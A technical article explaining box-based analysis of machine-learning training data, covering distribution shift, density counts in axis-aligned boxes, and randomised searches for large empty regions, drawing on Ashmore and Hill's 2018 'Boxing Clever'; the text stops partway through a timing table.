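# Box-based analysis of training data for detecting distribution shift in deployed machine learning

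## Training data, distribution shift and axis-aligned boxes

Box-based analysis is a family of methods for describing a machine-learning model's training data. An engineer draws boxes in the space of possible inputs, with a lower and an upper bound for every measured quantity, and checks which items of training data fall inside. Before the model is deployed, the engineer can use the boxes to find conditions that the data barely covers. After deployment, the same boxes help to check whether incoming inputs still resemble the training data. The methods need little computing power, and a person can read their results directly. The form described here comes from "Boxing Clever", a short 2018 paper by Rob Ashmore and Matthew Hill of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl).

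Machine-learning systems need such checks because they "tend to fail silently" (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018, *Failing Loudly*). Conventional software can often raise an error when it receives something its programmer did not foresee, but a machine-learning model turns almost any list of numbers of the right length into an output, and the output for a strange input looks like any other.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere a few hours ahead and repeats the step to reach several days. The researchers took its training data, which runs from 1979 to 2015, and removed every sample with a sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Low pressure marks a strong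 cyclone, so this removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5. They then tested the network on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. For Hurricane Lee of 2023, every forecast had the storm weakening at first, and over five days the predicted pressure never fell below 980 hPa, whereas Category 5 begins at about 970 hPa. The network had forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". On ordinary global weather it was as accurate as a version trained on the full data, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem. Another version, trained with the same number of samples removed at random, still forecast the strong storms fairly well, so the failure was not caused by having less data.

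An input can be unlike the training data even if each of its features is within the training range. Pressures below 988 hPa were common in the reduced data, but only outside the tropics, where a different kind of storm produces them. Suppose each storm is described by its latitude and central pressure. Hurricane Lee is within the training range for each feature, but it falls inside a box, spanning tropical latitudes and pressures below 988 hPa, that contains no training data. A model can also have some skill on inputs unlike its training data. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic, the network kept some skill on strong storms in that basin because it had learned from those in the other. An alarm on those storms would have correctly identified a gap in the training data, but would have been partly wrong as a prediction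 that the model would fail.

None of this shows how well current weather models perform. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts of 41 storms from 2025. A newer model, FGN, gave better probabilistic track forecasts than Europe's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of them, although it still underestimated peak winds. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that AI models now beat that ensemble on record heat too, but leaves open whether they have limits in extrapolating beyond their training data.

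### Kinds of shift, and which of them the inputs reveal

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met in operation. Let $X$ be the input and $Y$ the correct output. Their joint distribution is the product of $P(X)$, how often each input occurs, and $P(Y \mid X)$, the correct output for a given input. It is also the product of $P(Y)$, how common each output is, and $P(X \mid Y)$, the inputs that go with a given output. Shifts are usually named for the factor that changes. The definitions and examples below follow DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a software library that checks data sets. In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, as when a vehicle detector trained on clear daytime images meets heavy fog, which doesn't change which vehicles are trucks. In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes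 while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same, as when targets made up half of the training images but are rare in service. In concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes while $P(X)$ stays the same, as when a new vehicle variant looks like an existing class but belongs in another. Real shifts often mix all of these.

A method that sees only inputs can detect a change in $P(X)$ and nothing else. Covariate shift is therefore within its reach, given enough inputs. Label shift usually is as well, because

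$$P(X) = \sum_y P(X \mid Y=y)\,P(Y=y),$$

and new weights in the sum move the total, unless the classes have much the same inputs. Concept shift is out of reach. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) makes the point with cats and dogs that swap names overnight while the pictures stay as they were: from the pictures alone, nobody could tell that anything had happened.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured how sharp this limit is in *When to Trust a PFN*. They built a monitor that needs no labels for the batch under test. It monitors TabPFN, a pre-trained network that makes predictions for new tables of data without further training. On ten data sets they injected concept shift by permuting the class labels, which reduced accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. They evaluated the monitor by AUROC, here the probability that it scores a random shifted batch above a random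 unshifted one, with 0.5 for guessing. On nine of the ten data sets, AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. It changed more on the tenth, a forest-cover data set, because the way they sampled the test batches had slightly disturbed the inputs too. Under label shift, AUROC was 0.92 or more on seven data sets, but the monitor missed the shift on two data sets whose classes have heavily overlapping inputs (0.57 and 0.58).

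However, the label shifts barely changed accuracy, so the monitor raised alarms when little was wrong, and it raised none when accuracy collapsed. These shifts were artificial and applied at full strength, and natural ones are rarely so pure, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat an alarm based on inputs as a measure of damage. Box methods also work on inputs, so they have the same limit. One way to look specifically for label shift is to test the model's predictions instead of the raw inputs, as *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) proposes. The test then only has to handle a one-dimensional distribution, and it still needs no labels from operation.

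### One input or a whole batch

People who run a monitor may want to know whether a single input is unusual or whether a batch of inputs differs from the training data. The first question calls for anomaly detection, which gives the input a score or a yes-or-no answer. The second calls for a two-sample test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed under the null hypothesis that the training data and operational inputs come from the same distribution.

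A check on single inputs and a test on a batch can give different results. A batch of a thousand inputs can pass the test while containing three anomalies because, according to DataEval, a few anomalies can be diluted below the threshold of a batch test. Conversely, if a camera covered a whole city during training and now points at one street, each picture is ordinary but the batch is skewed. Rabanser and colleagues, who test batches, state that their framework cannot decide whether any given sample is in or out of distribution. A check on single inputs can run before anyone uses the prediction, while a batch test has to wait for the batch to fill.

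### Training data as requirements

Ashmore and Hill came to the subject from safety engineering. Anyone who wants to deploy a safety-critical system must argue, with evidence, that it is safe enough for its purpose. Ashmore and Hill expected any such argument about a machine-learning component to explicitly address the training data, because the data encodes the requirements the component should meet.

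In conventional safety-related software, engineers refine the requirements until a programmer can turn the lowest level into code without ambiguity, but nobody writes that lowest level for a trained model. In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019) argue that the training data stands in for it, in what they call an abstract form, and so deserves the same scrutiny as written requirements. Starting from DO-178C, the main safety document for aircraft software, they derive nine areas in which someone needs confidence in the data. One is sufficiency, which for them covers both the number and the diversity of examples, with sparse areas a notable concern.

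Banks and Ashmore's fictional example is a system that detects whether a drone has landed on rough ground. A neural network receives vertical acceleration, horizontal acceleration, height from a laser altimeter and airspeed, and classifies the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. If the recorded flights cover few weather conditions, the operator may have to restrict the drone's use until more data is available. The analogy with requirements is loose in one respect, because a written requirement covers every case it describes, whereas samples specify the right answer only at scattered points. As Banks and Ashmore acknowledge, the learning algorithm and the network's structure determine the output everywhere else. This is arguably another reason to find out where the samples lie.

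Ashmore and Hill also wanted to keep costs down, so they used low-complexity techniques that need no specialist hardware. They count samples in boxes to measure density, search for empty boxes and single-class boxes, and use nested boxes to compare batches with the training data. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the life of a model into data management, learning, verification and deployment. The box techniques are mainly useful for data management and deployment, though single-class boxes can also guide testing.

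### Samples, scaling and the box

A sample is one item of data, written as a list of $d$ numbers, one for each feature. The drone has $d = 4$. The training data consists of $n$ samples, and the input domain is the space of all values that the features can take. Since feet and knots are not comparable, Ashmore and Hill first rescale each feature. If $o_j^i$ is the original value of feature $j$ in sample $i$, and $\min_j$ and $\max_j$ are the smallest and largest values of that feature in the training data, the scaled value is

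$$s_j^i = \frac{o_j^i - \min_j}{\max_j - \min_j}$$

This is min-max scaling. If the recorded heights run from 0 to 400 feet, a height of 100 feet becomes 0.25. All training samples now lie in the unit cube, where every feature runs from 0 to 1. Operational inputs go through the same formula with the same minima and maxima, so a height of 500 feet becomes 1.25 and lands outside the cube. (A feature that never varies has to go, since the denominator would be zero.)

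A box has a lower bound $lo_j$ and an upper bound $hi_j$ for each feature. In the 2018 definition a sample is in the box if

$$lo_j < s_j^i < hi_j \quad \text{for } j = 1, \ldots, d$$

The test takes at most $2d$ comparisons, eight for the drone, and can stop at the first failure. Once the box is built, the number of comparisons does not depend on the size of the training set. Building the box also takes little computation. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019), which puts boxes around values inside neural networks, notes that the time to fit a tight box grows only in proportion to the number of features times the number of samples.

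### Why boxes, and what they ignore

Chemists faced the choice of shape earlier, because regulators want models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure to have a defined domain of applicability. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) evaluates ways to define this domain. A ball contains all points within some distance of the centre of the data. An ellipsoid does the same, but its distance measure corrects for correlation between features. The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains every sample.

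Testing a ball takes about as much computation as testing a box, but a ball merges differences in height, airspeed and acceleration into one number. Someone must then pick a threshold for that number, and Sahigara and colleagues found no strict rules in the literature for doing so. An ellipsoid needs a $d \times d$ matrix and, in general, on the order of $d^2$ multiplications per test. Checking whether a point lies in the hull usually means solving an optimisation problem over the training samples, and with many features the point is nearly always outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above about 100 dimensions a new sample almost surely falls outside the hull. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the computation useless once features outnumber samples. The training range, the smallest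 box that holds every training sample, always contains the hull, so it rejects fewer inputs.

The better argument for boxes is that people can read them. A box can be written as a sentence, such as "height lies between 0 and 40 feet and airspeed between 20 and 35 knots", which a pilot can dispute. *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (2023), a paper on explaining individual predictions, uses boxes rather than ellipsoids or regions with slanted sides for the same reason.

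The drawback is that a box treats each feature separately and ignores any dependence between them. If two scaled features never differ by more than 0.1, all samples lie in a strip along the diagonal of the unit square, with an area of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. If the samples reach both ends of the strip, the training range is the whole square, although no sample could occur in 81% of it. For the drone, Banks and Ashmore consider a faulty altimeter that reads 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing. Each value is ordinary by itself, so the input falls within the training range. Henzinger and colleagues note that a value outside the box certainly does not belong to the set that the box encloses, but a value inside may not belong to it either.

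Principal component analysis deals with linear correlation by rotating the axes to follow the main directions of the data. The new axes are mixtures of features, though, so the box can no longer be described in a readable sentence. According to Sahigara and colleagues, neither the rotated box nor the convex hull detects gaps in the interior. Ashmore and Hill acknowledged that their techniques assume features are unrelated, which is plainly false for the pixels of an image. For large image sets, they suggested boxing a representation with fewer dimensions instead.

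### Extreme samples

Min-max scaling uses the minimum and maximum of each feature, so a single outlier can distort it. *Compare the effect of different scalers on data with outliers*, an example from the software library scikit-learn, shows this with Californian housing data. Most blocks in the data set have an average occupancy between 0 and 6 people per household, but a few have more than 1,200. After scaling, the ordinary blocks fall between 0 and 0.005. A cube with sides of 0.1 at the low end covers occupancies up to about 120, so it does not constrain the occupancy of ordinary blocks.

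Rescaling does not affect whether a box contains a sample, provided the bounds are rescaled too. Rescaling matters when a technique compares lengths across features, for instance by using a cube with equal sides or by growing a box equally in all directions. The outlier causes problems even without a cube, because it widens the training range, so an operational input with an occupancy of 900 would pass. Scaling by percentiles is less sensitive to the outlier, but some of the data then falls outside the range from 0 to 1. It is often better to check first whether the odd samples are errors.

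The 2018 definitions also contain a smaller flaw. Ashmore and Hill describe the scaled samples as lying strictly within the unit cube, but their formula maps the smallest value of each feature to exactly 0 and the largest to exactly 1, which puts the extreme samples on the cube's faces. With strict inequalities, those samples are outside every box within the cube, including the cube itself. This often affects a handful of samples, but it can affect many when samples share a feature's smallest or largest value. In one of the three data sets Ashmore and Hill used, a collection of handwritten digits, every sample lies on a face.

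An empty box should be defined with strict inequalities, because it grows until samples touch its sides and must still count as empty when they do. Strict inequalities are wrong for the training range, since a monitor using them would reject the samples that set its bounds. Henzinger and colleagues include the bounds in the box, so their monitor never rejects an input used to build it.

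## Measuring how densely the input domain is sampled

Engineers usually don't control the process that produces their training data. They can't choose the wind on the day of a drone flight, for example, so some conditions end up with thousands of samples and others with three or four. Ashmore and Hill's first technique measures this unevenness by counting samples in boxes of equal size. An engineer chooses a side length, centres a cube of that size on a training sample, shifts the cube back inside the unit cube if any part sticks out, and counts the samples it contains. Repeating this for every training sample gives $n$ counts, which are higher in more densely sampled regions.

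### The size and position of the box

A cube with sides of 0.1 may be crowded in one data set and nearly always empty in another. Ashmore and Hill therefore set the size through $x$, the number of samples the box would contain if the data were spread evenly. Suppose $n$ samples are uniform over the unit cube. Each one falls in a given box with a probability equal to the box's volume, which is $l^d$ for a box with sides of length $l$. The expected number of samples in the box is then $n\,l^d$, and setting this equal to $x$ gives

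$$l = \left(\frac{x}{n}\right)^{1/d}$$

Ashmore and Hill used $x = 1$ and $x = 10$ on three public data sets. Iris contains four measurements of each of 150 flowers, so for $x = 10$ the box's side is $(10/150)^{1/4} \approx 0.51$. The box covers a fifteenth of the unit cube's volume but spans about half the range of every feature.

Pen Digits contains handwritten digits, each recorded as eight pairs of coordinates along the path of the pen, which makes 16 features. A list of data sets at Caltech gives it 7,494 training samples. Cover Type describes patches of forest in northern Colorado, each 30 by 30 metres, according to OpenML's *covertype* page. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists 581,012 of them, with 54 features. Ashmore and Hill dropped 44 of those features because they are yes-or-no flags, for things such as soil type, and kept the ten that vary continuously. (A rare soil type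 is therefore invisible to their analysis.) These sizes give the following side lengths, with an invented large data set for comparison:

| Data set | $n$ | $d$ | $l$ for $x = 1$ | $l$ for $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Cover Type | 581,012 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Pen Digits | 7,494 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Invented example | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.986 | 0.989 |

Cover Type has more features than Iris but smaller boxes, because it has almost 4,000 times as many samples.

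Boxes this large often stick out of the unit cube. If the Iris data were uniform, only about 6% of the boxes for $x = 10$ would fit without sliding. A box centred on a corner would have only a sixteenth of its volume inside the cube, and no training sample can lie outside the cube, so its count would be low for a reason unrelated to density. *First analytical coverage bounds of a fully specified nested sampling algorithm* (2026), a paper on a method for computing statistical integrals, describes the same edge effect for balls. Sliding each box back inside the cube ensures that samples are counted over the same volume everywhere. However, a sample near the edge is then no longer in the middle of its box, so the count for an Iris flower with a scaled petal length of 0 includes flowers with petal lengths up to 0.51.

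The 2018 definition uses strict inequalities, which exclude points on a box's bounds. All Pen Digits samples lie on faces of the unit cube, so every count for that dataset would be zero. Ashmore and Hill report high counts, so their program presumably treated the bounds differently. A density count should include points on the bounds.

### The percentile ratio and isolated samples

Ashmore and Hill summarise the counts by dividing their 99th percentile by their 1st. A ratio of 50 means that the counts for the most crowded 1% of samples are at least 50 times those for the least crowded 1%. They suggest that ratios under 100 may be reasonable and that ratios over 1,000 may need special justification. They base these thresholds only on their own experience and say there are no hard and fast rules. Some experimental designs deliberately concentrate samples in the more interesting parts of the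 input domain, so a high ratio isn't necessarily a fault, but they expect an explanation for it.

The thresholds also mean different things for data sets of different sizes. If each count includes the sample at the centre, it lies between 1 and $n$, so the ratio for Iris cannot exceed 150, however badly its samples cover the domain, while the ratio for Cover Type could in principle reach hundreds of thousands. The ratio can also miss a sparse region that contains less than 1% of the samples. If 500 out of 100,000 drone samples come from gusty weather, they could be scattered very thinly without changing the 1st percentile much.

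Ashmore and Hill also list the samples that are alone in their boxes, which they call outliers. In their experience, these samples give domain experts insight into the data. Outliers can have a disproportionate effect on the trained model, and some result from errors in data collection or preparation.

Some samples will be alone by pure chance, and how many depends heavily on $x$. *First analytical coverage bounds of a fully specified nested sampling algorithm* gives the probability that a ball contains none of a set of uniform points, and the same formula works for a box. Each of the other $n-1$ samples misses a box of volume $x/n$ with probability $1 - x/n$, so the probability that all of them miss it is

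$$\left(1 - \frac{x}{n}\right)^{n-1} \approx e^{-x}$$

For $x = 1$, this probability is about 37%. If the Pen Digits data were uniform, about 2,750 samples would be alone in their boxes, too many for a list of them to be useful for finding errors. For $x = 10$, the probability is about 0.005%, or less than one sample in the whole data set, so almost any isolated sample is worth checking.

However, a fault that lasts for two consecutive readings may produce two samples that are close together but far from all the others, so neither is alone in its box. It is safer to inspect the samples with the lowest counts, even if they are not alone in their boxes.

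### Results on the three data sets

In all three data sets, the boxes contained many more samples than they would if the data were uniform, and the excess was greater in the larger data sets. Some of this trend may be arithmetic, because no box can contain more than $n$ samples. For $x = 10$, a count can exceed the uniform expectation by a factor of at most 15 in Iris, about 750 in Pen Digits and about 58,000 in Cover Type. Three data sets are also not much evidence for a general rule, especially since they differ in subject and number of features.

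The handwritten digits show the method's use more clearly, because a person can look at them. Ashmore and Hill plotted the samples with the highest and lowest counts. The first is a typical 2. The second might be a 6 or perhaps an 8, but it would be an unusual example of either. The counts separated an ordinary digit from a strange one without using the class labels.

If the data is labelled, an engineer can repeat the analysis within one class. The sample with the highest count is then a typical member of the class, and the one with the lowest is unusual. As an example, Ashmore and Hill show the 2 from the sparsest region of 2s. This is useful when an unusual 2 resembles a common 7, because the 7s in its box would otherwise raise its count. Each class has fewer samples than the full dataset, so the boxes must be larger to keep the same $x$. Iris has 50 flowers of each species, and the side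 for $x = 10$ rises from 0.51 to 0.67.

Ashmore and Hill report that domain specialists find such samples informative, but did not test whether models make more mistakes in the sparse regions. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, argue that poor coverage creates a risk of a poor model but does not guarantee one. In classification, a sparse region far from the boundary between classes may hardly matter, because extra samples there would not refine the boundary. But they also cite a model trained on criminal records that was more than 75% accurate overall but did worse than random guessing for Hispanic women, because the data contained too few of them.

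### Scaling and correlated features

The counts depend on how the engineer scales the features. A feature with a few extreme values, such as occupancy in the California housing data, has almost no effect on the counts.

One remedy is to replace each value with its scaled rank, so that the median becomes 0.5 and every feature is uniform. *RanBox* (Dorigo, 2021) uses a transform of this kind before searching physics data for unusually dense boxes. After the transform, any unevenness in the counts must come from the way features combine. The transform also discards the spacing between values, so a housing block with 1,200 people per household ends up right beside the block with the next-highest value, however large the gap between them was. An engineer who wants to find sparse stretches of a single feature should keep the original spacing, perhaps after dealing with the extreme values.

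Correlation between features also raises the counts. In the extreme case, the ten Cover Type features would all rise and fall together, with the samples evenly spaced along the diagonal of the unit cube. A box with sides of 0.33 would then contain a third of the data, some 194,000 samples, instead of the ten expected from the formula, even though the samples are not clustered along the diagonal. The percentile ratio is less misleading than the raw counts here, because all the boxes contain the same number of samples and the ratio is 1. A count far above $x$ is therefore a sign that the features are related or that the samples are clustered, but an engineer can't tell which from the count alone.

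A density count can still find unusual combinations that a check of the training range misses. Suppose the drone's training data includes a sample from the faulty altimeter, which reads 100 feet (0.25 after scaling) during a landing. With 150 training samples and $x = 10$, the box around that sample reaches the ground and includes samples from drones that have landed. With 6,250 samples, the box's side shrinks to 0.2, so it covers heights from 60 to 140 feet and excludes the landed drones. The faulty sample is then alone in its box, unless a drone that was actually at that height produced similar readings.

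### Computing cost

Each of the $n$ boxes is checked against $n$ samples, so the work grows with the square of the number of samples. Iris has 22,500 pairs to check and Cover Type has about 338 billion, each needing up to 20 comparisons. Most checks stop before reaching the last feature. If the data were uniform and a box had sides of 0.33, two-thirds of the samples would be rejected on the first feature, and a check would cover 1.5 features on average. The boxes are independent, so they are easy to divide among processors.

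For Cover Type, Ashmore and Hill based the distribution on 100,000 randomly chosen samples. These are enough to estimate percentiles but not to list every isolated sample, because the other 481,012 samples have no boxes of their own.

### Counts and distances

An older way to study sampling density is to measure the distance from each sample to its nearest neighbour and look at the ratios of these distances. Ashmore and Hill chose counting because distance calculations can be inefficient on large data sets. Checking a box takes less computation than calculating a distance, but counting and a simple nearest-neighbour search both go through $n^2$ pairs, so counting is faster only by a constant factor.

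Counting the samples in each box is closely related to measuring nearest-neighbour distances, if the distance between two samples is their largest difference on any one feature. (Ashmore and Hill mention Manhattan distance, which adds the differences up, but the points within a given Manhattan distance form a diamond, not a cube.) Unless its box had to slide, a sample is alone in its box exactly when its nearest neighbour is at least $l/2$ away. A list of nearest-neighbour distances therefore identifies the isolated samples for every box size at once, whereas the engineer has to redo the count after changing $x$. The count has the advantage of including more than one neighbour. Two nearly identical samples in an otherwise empty region have tiny nearest-neighbour distances and look densely sampled, but with $x = 10$ their counts of 2 are still suspiciously low.

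Kernel density estimation, which *RanBox* offers as one way to find a starting box, replaces the hard edge with a gradual one. It places a bell curve on every sample and adds up the curves' heights, so near neighbours contribute more than distant ones. The user still has to choose the width of the curve, as with $x$.

All these measures describe how samples lie relative to one another, but they don't establish whether there are enough samples. If an engineer doubles the data set by drawing more samples from the same distribution, the formula shrinks the boxes and the counts stay roughly the same. Asudeh and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the distance. In their definition, a point is covered if at least $k$ training samples lie within a distance $\rho$ of it, and people who know the application choose both numbers. Adding data can then enlarge the covered region but never shrink it.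 Unlike the 2018 count, the definition also applies to points where there is no sample.

For two features, Asudeh and colleagues compute the uncovered region exactly. They divide the plane into cells according to which $k$ samples are nearest, and within each cell a point is covered if all $k$ of those samples are within $\rho$ of it. This becomes impractical with more than a few features, so they then approximate the region using random points.

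DataEval provides a version for images, after another program has turned each image into a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Its fixed-radius option uses a ball with volume $2k/n$, which would contain $2k$ samples if the data were uniform, and marks a sample as uncovered if the ball has fewer than $k$. This is Ashmore and Hill's sizing rule with a ball in place of a cube. The recommended minimum for $k$, 20 to 50, comes from a 1976 book on sampling. By default, DataEval adapts the radius so that a set share of the samples, normally 1%, counts as uncovered. This is convenient for choosing images to inspect, but it flags the same share of samples however good or bad the data set is.

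### Data with many features

For a million samples with 1,000 features, a box expected to contain one sample has sides of 0.986, so it covers 98.6% of each feature's range. For a box expected to contain ten samples, the side grows only to 0.989.

A count in such a box is no longer local. After sliding, the box includes every value between 0.014 and 0.986 on every feature, wherever it started. A sample with all its features in that interval falls inside all one million boxes, which differ only in the thin strips they leave out at the edges. Uniform samples nearly always land in at least one of the 1,000 excluded strips, so the expected count is still 1. Real features, however, often have few values near their extremes. If each excluded strip held only one sample, the box would contain at least 999,000 of the million. The count would then give some information about extreme values but almost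 none about a sample's neighbourhood.

The problem starts well before 1,000 features. Once $l$ exceeds 0.5, all boxes overlap in the middle of the unit cube. Keeping $l$ below 0.5 requires more than $x\,2^d$ samples. For $x = 10$ and four features, this threshold is 160 samples, slightly more than Iris has. It rises to 655,360 for the 16 features of Pen Digits and to about $10^{302}$ for 1,000 features.

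Using balls does not solve this problem. For 10,000 samples, 128 features and $k = 20$, DataEval's formula gives a radius of about 2.7, although no feature spans more than 1. Most of the ball lies outside the unit cube, and it is too large to be moved fully inside. Uniformly distributed samples would be about 4.6 apart on average, so nearly all of them would count as uncovered.

Ashmore and Hill warned that their techniques may be less informative in very high dimensions, and they left larger data sets to future work. They suggested first reducing images to fewer dimensions, which would make the boxes smaller. If the million samples had ten features instead of 1,000, the box for $x = 1$ would have sides of 0.25, small enough for a local count. Rabanser and colleagues provide some indirect support for this approach, as they found that tests for distribution shift worked best when a pre-trained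 classifier had reduced the dimensions first. Dorigo's search can also reduce the number of features before it examines random subsets of perhaps six to ten at a time.

However, a reduced representation changes what the count means. Two images are close if the program that made the representation gives them similar numbers, even if they differ in ways that those numbers don't reflect. For example, if fog has little effect on the numbers, a handful of foggy images may sit among thousands of clear ones and appear well sampled.

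## Finding large empty boxes and single-class boxes

Every density count starts from a sample, so the counts give no information about regions without samples. To find such regions, Ashmore and Hill's second technique searches for large empty boxes, using a method from *Big Holes in Big Data* (Lemley, Jagodzinski and Andonie, 2017).

Nearly all of an input domain is empty, even with plenty of data. *Into the Void* (Zhang, Estro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with four settings, each with 50 levels. Measuring 10,000 of its 6.25 million possible configurations covers 0.16% of them. Most empty regions, or holes, are therefore uninteresting, but a large one may matter. *Discovering Interesting Holes in Data* (Liu, Ku and Hsu, 1997) explains that a hole can occur either because the database contains too few cases or because the combination of values is impossible.

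Suppose the drone's training data has no landings with strong horizontal acceleration. If the operator flew only on calm days, the data is incomplete, and someone should record landings in gusty weather. More flying won't fill a hole at zero height and very high airspeed, because a drone on the ground can't move through the air that fast. An operational input inside that hole suggests a broken sensor. The search finds both holes in the same way, so only someone who knows drones can tell them apart. Lemley and colleagues advise users to ignore small holes and combinations they already know to be impossible.

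### Why exact search is impractical

An empty box is maximal if no side can move outwards without the box taking in a sample or leaving the unit cube. The largest empty box is always maximal. With one feature, a program can find it by sorting the values and taking the widest gap between neighbours. With more features, moving one side inwards may let another move outwards.

The obvious exact method takes every possible set of $2d$ bounds from the samples and checks whether each resulting box is empty. According to *On the largest empty axis-parallel box amidst n points* (Dumitrescu and Jiang, 2009), this takes on the order of $n^{2d+1}$ steps, or about $4 \times 10^{19}$ for the 150 flowers in Iris. *Faster Algorithms for Largest Empty Rectangles and Boxes* (Chan, 2021) reduced the time to roughly $n^{(5d+2)/6}$ for four or more features. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that is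 about $10^8$ steps for Iris, which is easy, but about $10^{50}$ for Cover Type, which has ten features and 581,012 samples.

A much better exact algorithm is unlikely because the problem is NP-hard when the number of features is part of the input. An algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially with both samples and features would also solve a large class of other problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. Dumitrescu and Jiang credit the NP-hardness proof to Backer and Keil. Chan adds that, under a common conjecture, the exponent of $n$ must grow in proportion to $d$.

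Another idea is to list all the maximal empty boxes and pick the largest, but Dumitrescu and Jiang show that their number can reach order $n^d$. Lemley and colleagues quote an upper bound of order $n^{d-1}$, which is too low even for two features, where earlier work had already found order $n^2$ maximal rectangles. For a data set with 5,522 samples and 39 features, they calculate $5522^{28}$, or about $6 \times 10^{104}$ boxes. Their own formula gives an exponent of 38, and the corrected one gives 39, or about $10^{146}$ boxes, apart from a factor that depends on $d$. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, since no computer could list even $10^{104}$ boxes.

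Accepting a slightly smaller box doesn't make the search much faster either, if the user still wants a guarantee on the box's volume. Dumitrescu and Jiang's algorithm finds a box with at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the largest volume. Its running time is nearly proportional to $n$ when there are few features, but it includes a factor of $(8ed/\varepsilon^2)^d$, where $e \approx 2.718$. For ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this factor alone is about $10^{43}$.

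### A randomised search

Lemley and colleagues give up the guarantee. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Remove any feature that never varies, scale the others to run from 0 to 1, and make a sorted list of the distinct values of each feature.
2. Choose a random point in the unit cube. For each feature, look up the nearest values below and above the point in the sorted list. These $2d$ values are the bounds of the first box.
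3. Grow the box until a sample or a face of the cube blocks every side.
4. Record the box and start again from a new random point.

The first box is certain to be empty, because no sample has a value strictly between two neighbours in a sorted list. This condition is stricter than necessary, because it puts every sample outside the box on all features when one feature would be enough. The first box is therefore usually tiny in a large data set, and the result depends mostly on how the box grows.

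Lemley and colleagues describe three growth strategies. The first extends the box as far as possible along one feature before moving on to the next. It tends to produce boxes that span the whole range of most features and are narrow in a few. These boxes are easy to describe, since the description can leave out any feature whose whole range the box spans. The second strategy, which Ashmore and Hill use, grows all sides equally, and each side stops when something blocks it. It favours boxes with similar widths on every feature. The third grows each feature by random amounts until the box can grow no further, to avoid favouring any particular shape. In all three, the program shuffles the order of the features, because otherwise the feature that always came last would usually end up too narrow.

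The search has no natural stopping point. Ashmore and Hill suggest either using a fixed number of starts or stopping when the last $r$ starts have not produced a larger box.

### An example with five samples

Suppose a dataset has two features and contains the samples (0.1, 0.8), (0.3, 0.3), (0.6, 0.1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.9), and the random start is (0.5, 0.5). The sorted values of the first feature are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the start lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The sorted values of the second are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the start lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The first box therefore spans 0.4 to 0.6 in the first feature and 0.3 to 0.6 in the second, with an area of 0.06.

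All four sides now move outwards at the same speed. After each has moved 0.1, the left side meets the sample (0.3, 0.3) and stops. After another 0.1, the right side meets (0.8, 0.6) and the bottom meets (0.6, 0.1). Only the top can still move, and it stops when it meets (0.4, 0.9). The final box spans 0.3 to 0.8 horizontally and 0.1 to 0.9 vertically, with an area of 0.40. It is maximal because a sample blocks each side.

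The box from 0.1 to 0.8 by 0.3 to 0.9 is also empty and contains the starting point, but it is larger, with an area of 0.42. Equal growth missed it because the bottom had already dropped to 0.2 when the left side reached the sample at (0.3, 0.3). If the bottom had still been at 0.3, the left side could have passed over that sample and continued to 0.1.

The other strategies give different boxes from the same start. If the program widens the first feature completely before the second, the box spans 0 to 1 in the first feature and 0.3 to 0.6 in the second, for an area of 0.30. The opposite order gives an area of 0.20. Growing the sides by random amounts can produce the largest box, for example if the left side jumps to 0.2 before the bottom moves. A different start can also help, since equal growth from (0.5, 0.7) ends at the box with an area of 0.42. The program has to repeat the search because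 a single start gives a maximal box that may not be the largest.

### Cost and measured speed

Each feature allows at most $n$ expansions, so growing a box takes at most $dn$ of them. After each expansion, the program checks whether the box is still empty, which takes up to $2d$ comparisons for each of $n$ samples. The total work is of order $d^2n^2$ (Lemley and colleagues write $k$ for the number of features, so they give it as $k^2n^2$). Doubling the number of features at most quadruples the work, whereas in an exact search it increases the exponent.

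This is consistent with the hardness result, because the $d^2n^2$ running time is for one start, and there is no limit on how many starts the search may need to find the largest box.

The formula also overestimates the work. For 39 features and 5,522 samples, it gives an upper limit of about $9 \times 10^{10}$ comparisons per box, which would take a processor about a minute. Lemley and colleagues generated 100,000 boxes in about 20 minutes on one processor, or 12 milliseconds each. A program using the first strategy also doesn't need to move a side one value at a time. It can find where the side will stop in a single pass through the samples, by looking for the nearest one within the bounds of all the other features, so the work grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $n^2$.

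To test the search, Lemley and colleagues compared it with their own implementation of the exact algorithm by Liu and colleagues, which saves time by ignoring boxes below a chosen size. They used the third growth strategy and averaged the times over 100 runs:

| Data set | Samples | Features | Exact algorithm (seconds) | Randomised search (seconds) |
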